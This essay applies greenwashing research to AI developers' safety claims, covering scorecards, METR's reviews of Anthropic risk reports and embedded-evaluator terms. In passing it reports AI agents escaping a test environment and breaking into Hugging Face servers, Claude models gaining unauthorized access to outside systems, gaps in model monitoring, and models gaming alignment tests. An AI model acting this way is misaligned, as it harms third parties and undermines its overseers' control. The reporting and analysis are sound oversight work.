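Exaggeration and excessive modesty are easier to compare when one scale covers both. Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, built such a scale for 54 electric utilities that reported to the US government's voluntary greenhouse gas registry between 1995 and 2003. The utilities also had to file records of the fuel they burned, which a corporate officer certified as true. Burning a given amount of coal or gas releases a known amount of carbon dioxide, so Kim and Lyon could calculate each utility's actual emissions and compare them with its claims:

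deviation = (reported reduction − actual reduction) / reported reduction.

A utility that reported a cut of 100,000 tons but achieved only 60,000 scores +40%. If it achieved 150,000, it scores −50%, and Kim and Lyon call this underreporting "brownwash".

The average deviation was only 2.5%, but the standard deviation was 54 percentage points. Many reports were close to the truth, while others were far too high or too low. The average also gives a small utility as much weight as a large one, which may be why it looks so small even though the participants' combined emissions rose.

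Kim and Lyon argue that the direction of the errors depended on whom a utility most needed to please. A growing utility needs permits for new or modified plants, so it wants regulators to think it is green. Deregulation removes the guarantee of a fair return on investment, so shareholders matter more, and they may see environmental spending as a waste. In two studies that Kim and Lyon cite, share prices fell by about 1% when companies announced voluntary emissions cuts.

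| Change in a utility's situation | Change in deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Output grows 10 percentage points faster | +2.4 |
| All its sales are in deregulated states instead of none | −13 |
| Annual profit is $100 million lower, under deregulation | −1.6 |

(Kim and Lyon's text describes a growth effect a hundred times larger, but their summary statistics suggest that they recorded growth as a fraction, not a percentage.)

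The three measures of outside scrutiny were a state's membership in the environmental group Sierra Club, the voting records of its members of Congress, and how often it took enforcement action against polluters. All three weakened the link between growth and exaggeration. Growing 10 points faster raised the deviation by an estimated 6.3 points in a state with no Sierra Club members, and by 2.3 points in a state with an average number. Scrutiny also weakened the link between low profits and understatement, though the evidence for this is weaker.

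Scrutiny therefore seems to have reduced both exaggeration and understatement in the reports. But the sample contains only utilities that chose to report. Kim and Lyon had found in earlier research that pressure from environmental groups made utilities less likely to join the registry, so scrutiny may also have reduced the number of reports.

Large utilities were more likely to take part. Among participants, revenue had no clear effect on exaggeration in most of the regressions. These regressions mainly measure how a utility's exaggeration changes as its own revenue changes, so they provide little evidence about how large utilities compare with small ones.

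### Do the greenest companies go quiet?

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat*, a 2026 working paper, examines silence among 1,512 large listed companies worldwide between 2003 and 2022. It scores each company's internal actions on 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it has a CSR committee, and its public disclosure on another 24, such as whether it reports on its efforts to cut greenhouse gases. The main finding is that companies that do more also disclose more, but only up to a point, after which disclosure falls (an inverted U).

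The paper explains this with a model in which more disclosure brings more scrutiny. Outsiders can't see whether a company is well run, so they start with a belief based on how many initiatives it has and revise that belief if they investigate. For example, a well-run company might pass an investigation 80% of the time and a badly run one 40%.

| Belief that the company is well run | After a pass | After a failure | Average result for a well-run company | Gain from scrutiny |
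|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 4% | 15% | 5 points |
| 35% | 52% | 15% | 45% | 10 points |
| 90% | 95% | 75% | 91% | 1 point |

Disclosure is costly, so a well-run company discloses most when outsiders are unsure whether to trust it, because scrutiny can then change their opinion the most. A company that everyone already trusts has little to gain from disclosing more.

The paper presents reputational threat as the cause of greenhushing, but its model doesn't quite support that, because scrutiny always helps a well-run company on average. The most trusted companies go quiet because publicity isn't worth it to them, which is closer to McDonnell and King's buffering than to the fear of hypocrisy in the index study.

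The evidence for the inverted U is also mixed. When the regressions group companies into ten bands by internal score, disclosure keeps rising all the way to the top band, though more slowly. It falls only when the regressions also adjust for the previous year's disclosure. Without that adjustment, a quadratic curve turns downward at an internal score of about 0.8 out of 1, well above the average of 0.41. But a quadratic can easily bend down at the end even if the relationship only levels off. With company fixed effects and the previous year's disclosure, the turning point drops to 0.45. Companies that already disclose nearly everything on the list have little room to add more, which could explain part of this pattern.

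The paper measures reputation by the absence of public controversies. Companies with no controversies disclosed slightly less than those with the worst record, by 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their disclosure peaked at a lower level of internal effort. The paper concludes that companies with good reputations disclose less to protect them. But a company may have no controversies because nobody is watching it. The result could also mean that companies disclose more after critics attack them, as McDonnell and King's findings would suggest. The difference in disclosure is also no longer statistically significant when the regressions compare each company with its own past.

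The regressions control for market value but don't test whether large companies go quiet sooner than small ones. Large and small companies may have different reasons for staying quiet. For small companies, the paper mentions a lack of expertise and the relative costs that Wickert and colleagues emphasize. It also mentions a survey in which nearly a quarter of 1,200 companies did not publicize their science-based emissions targets, though that figure alone doesn't show how many were afraid of criticism.

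### Louder claims, silence or better conduct

Suppose a company advertises a successful recycling program while hiding a chemical leak. After an attack, it could disclose the leak, stop advertising the program, or clean up the leak and report on both. All three responses end its selective disclosure, so a study that counts misleading claims would record the same success each time. But the public learns more from the first response and less from the second, and the environment improves only with the third. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that companies investors already expect to do well will choose the second response.

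An attack can also lead a company to change both its conduct and its publicity. McDonnell and King cite King's earlier finding that boycotts with more press coverage were more likely to win concessions. The additional press releases could therefore come from companies that gave in to the campaigners as well as from companies that ignored them, and the average would hide any difference in how the two groups behaved.

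After an attack, companies probably avoid claims that critics can easily turn against them. A gift to a museum has little to do with a boycott over working conditions, so critics would find it hard to use against the company. An environmental award is easy to verify, but critics can compare it with the company's worst environmental failure. Outside verification may therefore do little to prevent greenhushing. This is still a conjecture, because no study in this group compares easy-to-check and hard-to-check claims at the same company.

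There is better evidence that the audience matters. After deregulation changed whom the utilities most needed to please, their reports shifted toward understatement, even though campaigners had not attacked them. The registry was public, so a utility couldn't show regulators a flattering figure and hide it from shareholders, and famous companies face the same constraint with almost everything they publish.

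## Evidence on the safety claims of AI developers

Safety-washing means making an AI developer's safety work look more substantial than it is. Like greenwashing, it can involve false claims, selective disclosure or decoupling.

About a dozen companies, known as frontier AI developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. That is too few for the regressions that researchers use to study greenwashing, so most of the evidence consists of scorecards and individual cases. The best-known developers rank highest on some of the scorecards, but they also appear in the best-documented failures.

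### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on evidence it had published itself by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

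| Signed | Share of indicators met | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

(The paper's text gives Adobe 37%, but its averages only add up if the figure is 50%.)

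The first signatories, which included the most prominent developers, scored much higher than the later ones. Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time explains the gap, since both 2023 groups had more than 15 months. They suggest that the first group's business practices were closer to the commitments. The White House may also have written the commitments around what those seven companies were already doing. The scores don't show whether signing changed any company's conduct.

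General fame doesn't seem to explain the scores. Apple, one of the most valuable and famous companies in the world, came last. It had signed only five months before the cutoff, but Nvidia and IBM had signed earlier and still met only about half of the indicators. Anthropic was far smaller than any of them and came second. The high scorers were all prominent in frontier AI, which is closer to domain-specific visibility. However, some of the later signatories barely develop their own models, so parts of the commitments hardly apply to them.

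Inflection is an exception among the first seven companies. It was the only one that didn't respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked them a year later what they had done. Its score of 37% equals that of the lowest-scoring companies in the second group.

The study mainly measures disclosure. A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate public evidence, even though only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

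The study also gave companies credit for constructive steps even when other conduct contradicted them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. A company that had decoupled its policies from its practice could therefore score well.

In outline,

score = share of promises kept × share of kept promises that the company documents.

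Suppose two developers each keep 80% of their promises, and a scorecard counts only the kept promises that are documented. One developer has a large communications department and documents 90% of what it does, so it scores 72%. The other documents half and scores 40%. Publicity raises a company's score on such a scorecard, but in records of exposed greenwashing, being well known makes misconduct more likely to be detected and counted, so the same company could easily rank best on the scorecard and worst in a list of incidents.

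### Two indices, two rankings

The leading developers do less well on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores only how openly developers describe the resources they used to build a model, the model itself and its use in society. In principle, a developer that admitted to doing little safety testing could outscore one that tested thoroughly without disclosing it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). AI21 Labs, a much less famous developer, raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. The index attributes the five large developers' scores to a shared incentive to avoid a low score and little reason to stand out. Legitimacy pressure would then be enough to produce an acceptable report, but no more. Alternatively, leading developers may disclose less because they have more secrets worth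 keeping from competitors.

The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The average also depends on which companies each edition covers, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that a typical developer became that much more secretive. Scores also seem to depend on effort, since companies that wrote their own transparency reports and worked more closely with the index's team scored considerably higher.

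The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade safety practice itself. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas against absolute standards. The final column below is a rough calculation from each company's overall score and its grade for information sharing.

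| Company | Overall score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Information sharing | Average of the other five areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ (3.3) | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B− (2.7) | 2.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B− (2.7) | 1.9 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ (1.3) | 1.3 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | D (1.0) | 0.9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | D (1.0) | 0.8 |
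| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D (1.0) | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | D− (0.7) | 0.4 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | D− (0.7) | 0.3 |

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved, and four got worse. Meta has also improved since the 2024 edition, when it failed and Anthropic led with a C, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

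The three top-ranked companies are very well known, but being well known is not enough for a high rank. Elon Musk's xAI is too, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

The grades also depend on what companies publish. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It sent all nine companies a questionnaire, and the five that answered have the five highest grades. Answering gave the experts more evidence to credit, and taking part was itself one of the 37 indicators. ESG ratings that reward disclosure have a similar problem.

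Neither index measures the gap between what companies disclose and what they do. Subtracting the last column of the table from the information-sharing grade would not measure it well, because that grade also covers matters such as lobbying and support for public statements, not just how favorably a company presents itself. The difference is between 0.5 and 0.8 for the top three companies and between 0 and 0.4 for the other six, which would make the companies with the best safety grades look like the worst safety-washers. But Mistral, for example, scores so low on both that its difference could hardly be large.

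The institute reports that reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. This is the closest it comes to a finding about the gap between what companies say and what they do, but it is a judgment about three companies, and the institute doesn't score the mismatch.

It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger levels. A company that openly withdraws a pledge brings its words closer to its deeds by promising less, which is similar to greenhushing rather than a form of decoupling. Only companies that have made a pledge can be found to have weakened it. The headline of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused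 on this retreat by the leading developers, although three other companies had failed the assessment altogether.

### An outside check of Anthropic's risk report

These scorecards are based mostly on companies' unverified statements. Reviews of a specific safety claim by someone with access to nonpublic material are rarer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did one in October 2026.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misalignment means a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. This was less reassuring than the company's previous report, which had rated the risk "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the 186-page document.

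In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe, so the low rating is not evidence of strong safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

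The reviewers read the internal version of the report, including examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is direct evidence that a developer's public account differed from its fuller record, and none of the scorecards can provide evidence of that kind. It doesn't show that Anthropic withheld the examples to look better, since developers may also keep such details private for security reasons.

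Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they assessed Anthropic's argument without testing its models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed before publication.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from AI that automates research was very low for its models at the time. METR did not think the company's report adequately supported that conclusion (METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

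A true statement can still leave out something important. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the real figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The omission wasn't entirely self-serving, because the private version also said the central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

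Readers can't fully check METR's own conclusions either. A related report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

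### Late, missing and contradicted reports

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' activity. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company came across transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported it in September, after a search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious.

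Anthropic's July disclosure omitted a fourth incident, but the company apparently didn't know about it when it published, so the omission wouldn't count as greenwashing under Lyon and Maxwell's model. That model holds fixed how well a company knows its own record. Here, preparing for an outside review improved that knowledge, so scrutiny had an effect besides raising the chance of punishment.

The August risk report contained another late correction. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (automated filters) and therefore revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk.

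Anthropic also retracted a claim about the hacking incidents, according to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company whose complaints are reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin says the company had written to Congress blaming the incidents on a technical misconfiguration and saying they weren't evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better but defended its overall record, pointing to costly steps such as strict safeguards against biological misuse and support for a California AI safety law. He also said something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism practically every day.

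Missing reports are more common among developers that get less attention. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no safety framework, the document in which a developer explains how it will manage severe risks. It also urged Mistral to publish a full one. These four companies have made fewer promises and published fewer reports, so a list of contradicted safety claims would make them look better than Anthropic, even though the institute graded all four far lower.

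Decoupling seems to occur among the better-known companies too. The institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. It described xAI's risk thresholds as effectively non-binding, because no procedure linked a breach to a decision about whether to release a model.

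Much of the evidence against Anthropic comes from Anthropic itself or from evaluators to whom it gave access. Comparing the number of failures it has published with the number from a developer that publishes little would penalize Anthropic for looking for problems, so these cases can't show which company has had more failures.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders can also learn about problems at a developer from its employees, which is partly why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers attracted much attention. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) appeared on October 2, a week before the company issued a public statement.

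OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over what it called a "breach of trust", Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of the alleged violations.

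The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

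The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have enforced a legitimate confidentiality rule, used the rule to get rid of inconvenient employees, or enforced it more strictly than it would have against someone else. The researchers also feared that communications about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If so, outsiders will probably hear about fewer problems at OpenAI, and its record could look better even if its conduct hasn't improved. A similar dispute at a small developer might never have made the news.

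### Too few companies and no measure of safety

With nine companies, a correlation between visibility and safety grades has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. The correlation between company size and stated intent in Bowen's meta-analysis was 0.13, and detecting one that weak would usually take around 460 companies. AI developers also respond to the same laws and competitors, so nine of them provide less evidence than nine independent companies would.

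A larger sample wouldn't help much without a better measure of safety. Kim and Lyon could check claims against utilities' fuel records, but researchers have no agreed equivalent for AI. They can test how often a model refuses a dangerous request, but the Future of Life Institute warns that benchmark results should be treated as a minimum, not a complete assessment.

A developer's record so far is also weak evidence of its risk of causing a rare disaster. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 5% chance. After three years, the safer developer has a 97% chance of a clean record, and the more dangerous one still has an 86% chance. Most of the time, both could truthfully advertise that they had never caused a catastrophe.

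## What the corporate findings imply for AI developers

The greenwashing studies suggest which kinds of scrutiny restrain a company and which only give it more reason to make claims, but they can't be used to rank AI developers by honesty. How well each finding applies to AI developers depends on whether its cause also exists in the AI industry.

### Press coverage, analysts and people who can check

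Studies that counted articles found little sign that press coverage restrains greenwashing, and this probably also applies to leading AI developers, which get enormous coverage. Much of that coverage concerns safety, but reporters without access to internal records can rarely test whether a developer's monitoring works. For restraining false claims, most of it is therefore closer to generic visibility than to domain-specific visibility.

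The finding that applies best to AI developers is that firms exaggerate less when someone can check the particular claim. The evidence for this is only suggestive, but the reasoning isn't specific to pollution. AI safety claims differ greatly in who can check them.

| Claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| The released model refuses to help build weapons | Users and independent researchers, by trying |
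| The company ran the tests its own policy requires | Staff, evaluators with internal access, regulators who can demand documents |
| Monitors cover all use of the models inside the company | Staff and evaluators with internal access |
| The model has no hidden goals | Nobody with confidence, including the developer |

Users are by far the largest group, but they see only the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

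An AI developer's staff know the most about its safety practices, and they are also among the people its safety claims are meant to persuade. A developer that recruits researchers by promising to take safety seriously may lose them if they see that it doesn't. This could make false claims riskier for a developer than for a cruise line, whose passengers don't see how the ship is run. The risk of losing staff deters false claims only if staff can leave or speak out without being punished, which the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals puts in doubt.

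The findings on financial analysts apply poorly to AI developers. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud are part of companies that have been publicly traded for years, and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The other five became prominent as private companies. Even at listed companies, analysts seem to restrain environmental claims mainly when emissions affect the company's value. Analysts who follow Alphabet, Google's parent, have little reason to study its safety reports unless a failure would threaten sales.

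One result from the broker mergers may carry over better. Losing an analyst mattered most at companies that few analysts had followed. If the same is true of evaluators, the first one at a lightly watched developer would do more good than a fifth at OpenAI. So far, evaluators have mostly gone to famous companies. The participants in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But evaluators specialize more than analysts do, so a fifth might examine claims the other four had not.

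### What evaluators may see and publish

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, access to a developer's internal records would raise α, the chance of exposure, mainly by making problems easier to detect. Whether anyone outside then learns of a problem depends on the terms of publication.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. It is also working with other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

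OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The table compares three of the arrangements. The Anthropic terms come from Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company. The OpenAI terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo's statements quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

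| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified. |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, examining whether models try to subvert their developers' control | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. |
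| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions of nonpublic information. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehavior that the company's monitors may have missed. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

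The ban on results about internal models matters because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see them, but the public won't.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the program fell far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet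 for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Judging by the terms announced so far, Altman's September promise of access for evaluators looks like mild decoupling. But the assessors were free to publish their conditions, and NPR reported the shortfall within two days. Although nobody could check the promise when he made it, a promise about access is unusually easy to check once the evaluators arrive.

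Redactions can limit even a well-informed evaluator. Suppose an evaluator detects 80% of a developer's misleading claims but can publish the evidence for only half of those. The chance of exposure is then 40% if the public ignores conclusions that come without evidence, and 80% if it trusts the evaluator completely. METR faced this problem in its November assessment of Anthropic, because the company mostly redacted the most informative evidence. METR reports that Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from that assessment, a broader right than the preset categories in the October arrangement. METR could at least list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

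Evaluators may also hold back criticism. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that it has no authority Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Financial analysts have a similar reason to go easy on managers who might stop talking to them. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports are evidence that it doesn't hold back, but the real test will be how it handles a finding that would seriously damage the company.

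Evaluators also need expertise. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that access should come with skilled evaluators and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Gao and Chen had the same worry about the expertise of Chinese analysts.

Outside review can also lead a company to correct a claim. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February report on automated research. METR said it expected the company to revise the public report to match.

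### Fines for misleading statements

Two laws now penalize some misleading safety claims. One of them, California's SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers, defined by the computing power they use for training, to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only these large developers face penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

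Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can be fined for, among other things, giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A misleading blog post is not grounds for a fine on its own, though it could accompany a breach of another duty. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate models itself, so the act can raise the chance of detection as well as the penalty.

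These sums differ enormously. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue could gain $100 million from a misleading statement, with a 20% chance of being caught. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so the expected fine would be $0.2 million and η, the expected penalty divided by the gain, would be 0.002. If the statement also misled the Commission, the EU maximum would be $300 million, the expected fine $60 million, and η 0.6. Actual fines would probably be well below the maximum. Unless California prosecutors can count many violations, the main deterrent there is still damage to a company's reputation.

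Both laws punish larger companies more. Under California's SB 53, a developer below the revenue threshold pays no penalty. In the EU, the maximum fine rises with turnover above €500 million, but a developer with €50 million in turnover could in theory still owe €15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. This makes silence harder, and the disclosure model shows why that could backfire. Take the company from the earlier examples that investors expect to do well (r = 0.8, θ = 0.5), with $10 million to gain from hiding a failure:

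- At η = 0.6, silence is worth $12.7 million and overclaiming $12 million, so the company says nothing. If the law forces it to publish at least one result, overclaiming is worth $10.7 million even after investors come to expect it, and full disclosure only $10 million. The company overclaims.
- At η = 0.9, overclaiming is worth at most $9 million, so the same law produces full disclosure.

A duty to publish needs to carry a substantial penalty, or companies that would have said nothing may publish misleading statements instead. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and information that could threaten security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

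The California law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model is similarly lenient toward a manager who didn't know about a failure. Such an exemption is fair, but it rewards companies for not looking hard for problems. The duty to assess catastrophic risks should reduce that temptation, provided someone checks the quality of the assessments.

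### What a developer gains by looking safe

Competition also increases the benefit of looking safe. A developer that looks safe may win cautious business customers, attract researchers and persuade lawmakers not to regulate it. Mowshowitz writes that Altman made his pledge of access in response to one from Anthropic. OpenAI matched its rival's promise very quickly, but its first program took about two months and offered less. Competition may therefore improve promises faster than practice, though it may still improve practice somewhat. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to create it.

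The argument that large companies can make claims at little expense should apply to AI developers too, perhaps more strongly. A safety report costs a leading developer almost nothing compared with delaying a model. Expensive actions are better evidence of sincerity. According to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But outsiders can't watch a training run, so somebody with access needs to confirm these reports.

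### Predictions that could fail

If the risk of detection restrains developers, they should overclaim most on points that outsiders can't verify. Embedded evaluators could test this by taking safety reports published before they had access, sorting the claims by whether an outsider could have checked them at the time, and comparing equal numbers of each kind with internal records. The prediction fails if both kinds are equally accurate. This would use the evaluators' arrival much as researchers used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate hidden fraud. Counting exposed cases would be a bad test, because claims that nobody can check rarely get exposed.

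Anthropic's public statements about its monitoring and about how much AI speeds up its research fit the prediction, because outsiders couldn't check them. They don't test the prediction, though, because METR didn't examine a matching set of easily checked claims. Even that comparison would show only where claims are misleading, not whether anyone lied, since a developer might be honestly mistaken about its hidden records.

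A second prediction is that developers with good safety reputations may publish less if critics punish partial disclosure more than silence. Anthropic is a natural case to watch because its reports give critics so much to quote. After a well-publicized attack on a report, a researcher could compare the next edition with the previous one and with the reports of developers that critics had left alone. The prediction would fail if the well-regarded developer kept covering the same voluntary subjects in the same detail. The comparison should leave out disclosures the law requires, as well as information that would help competitors, which developers have other reasons to keep secret.

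The exposure records suggest a third prediction, that outsiders catch obscure developers less often than famous ones even when both overclaim at the same rate. Evaluators could test this by checking random samples of claims from a famous developer and an obscure one with the same effort and access. If far fewer of the obscure developer's claims were misleading, its clean record would be at least partly due to honesty. The main obstacle is consent, because a developer with little to gain from scrutiny has little reason to give evaluators access.

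### Where the comparison with pollution breaks down

The deterrence argument applies reasonably well to the many safety claims that concern the present, such as whether a company ran a test or switched on a monitor, because someone with access can check them now. It applies badly to general assurances that a future model will be safe. Unlike a factory's current emissions, the most serious harms that developers warn about lie in the future, so a misleading claim about catastrophic risk might go unpunished until it is too late for punishment to help. Research on greenwashing already has trouble with companies' promises about emissions decades away.

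AI has no equivalent of the utilities' fuel records, so nobody has an independent estimate of the danger to compare with what a developer discloses. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to game the test. She also says companies don't make structured, standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Embedded evaluators can partly address these problems by comparing public statements with internal evidence, which would reveal a developer that hides what it knows. The comparison wouldn't help if the developer is itself mistaken about the danger, and METR reports that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had more than one plausible interpretation.

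AI developers publicize the dangers of their own products, which oil companies seldom do. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, admitting a failure always lowers a company's value. Warning that an AI model is dangerously capable may raise it, because customers may infer that the model is powerful and regulators may infer that the company is responsible. A researcher who counted every such warning as candor would overestimate how candid the developer is.

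A warning about what a model can do, such as "our model is very good at finding security flaws", is close to an advertisement. The disclosure model applies mainly to embarrassing admissions that the company's controls failed, such as "our monitor missed an intrusion". A company can also issue general warnings while staying vague about its own situation. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's chief executive named AI's growing role in building new AI as his first concern in September, a month after the company had told the public less about its own acceleration than the private report contained.

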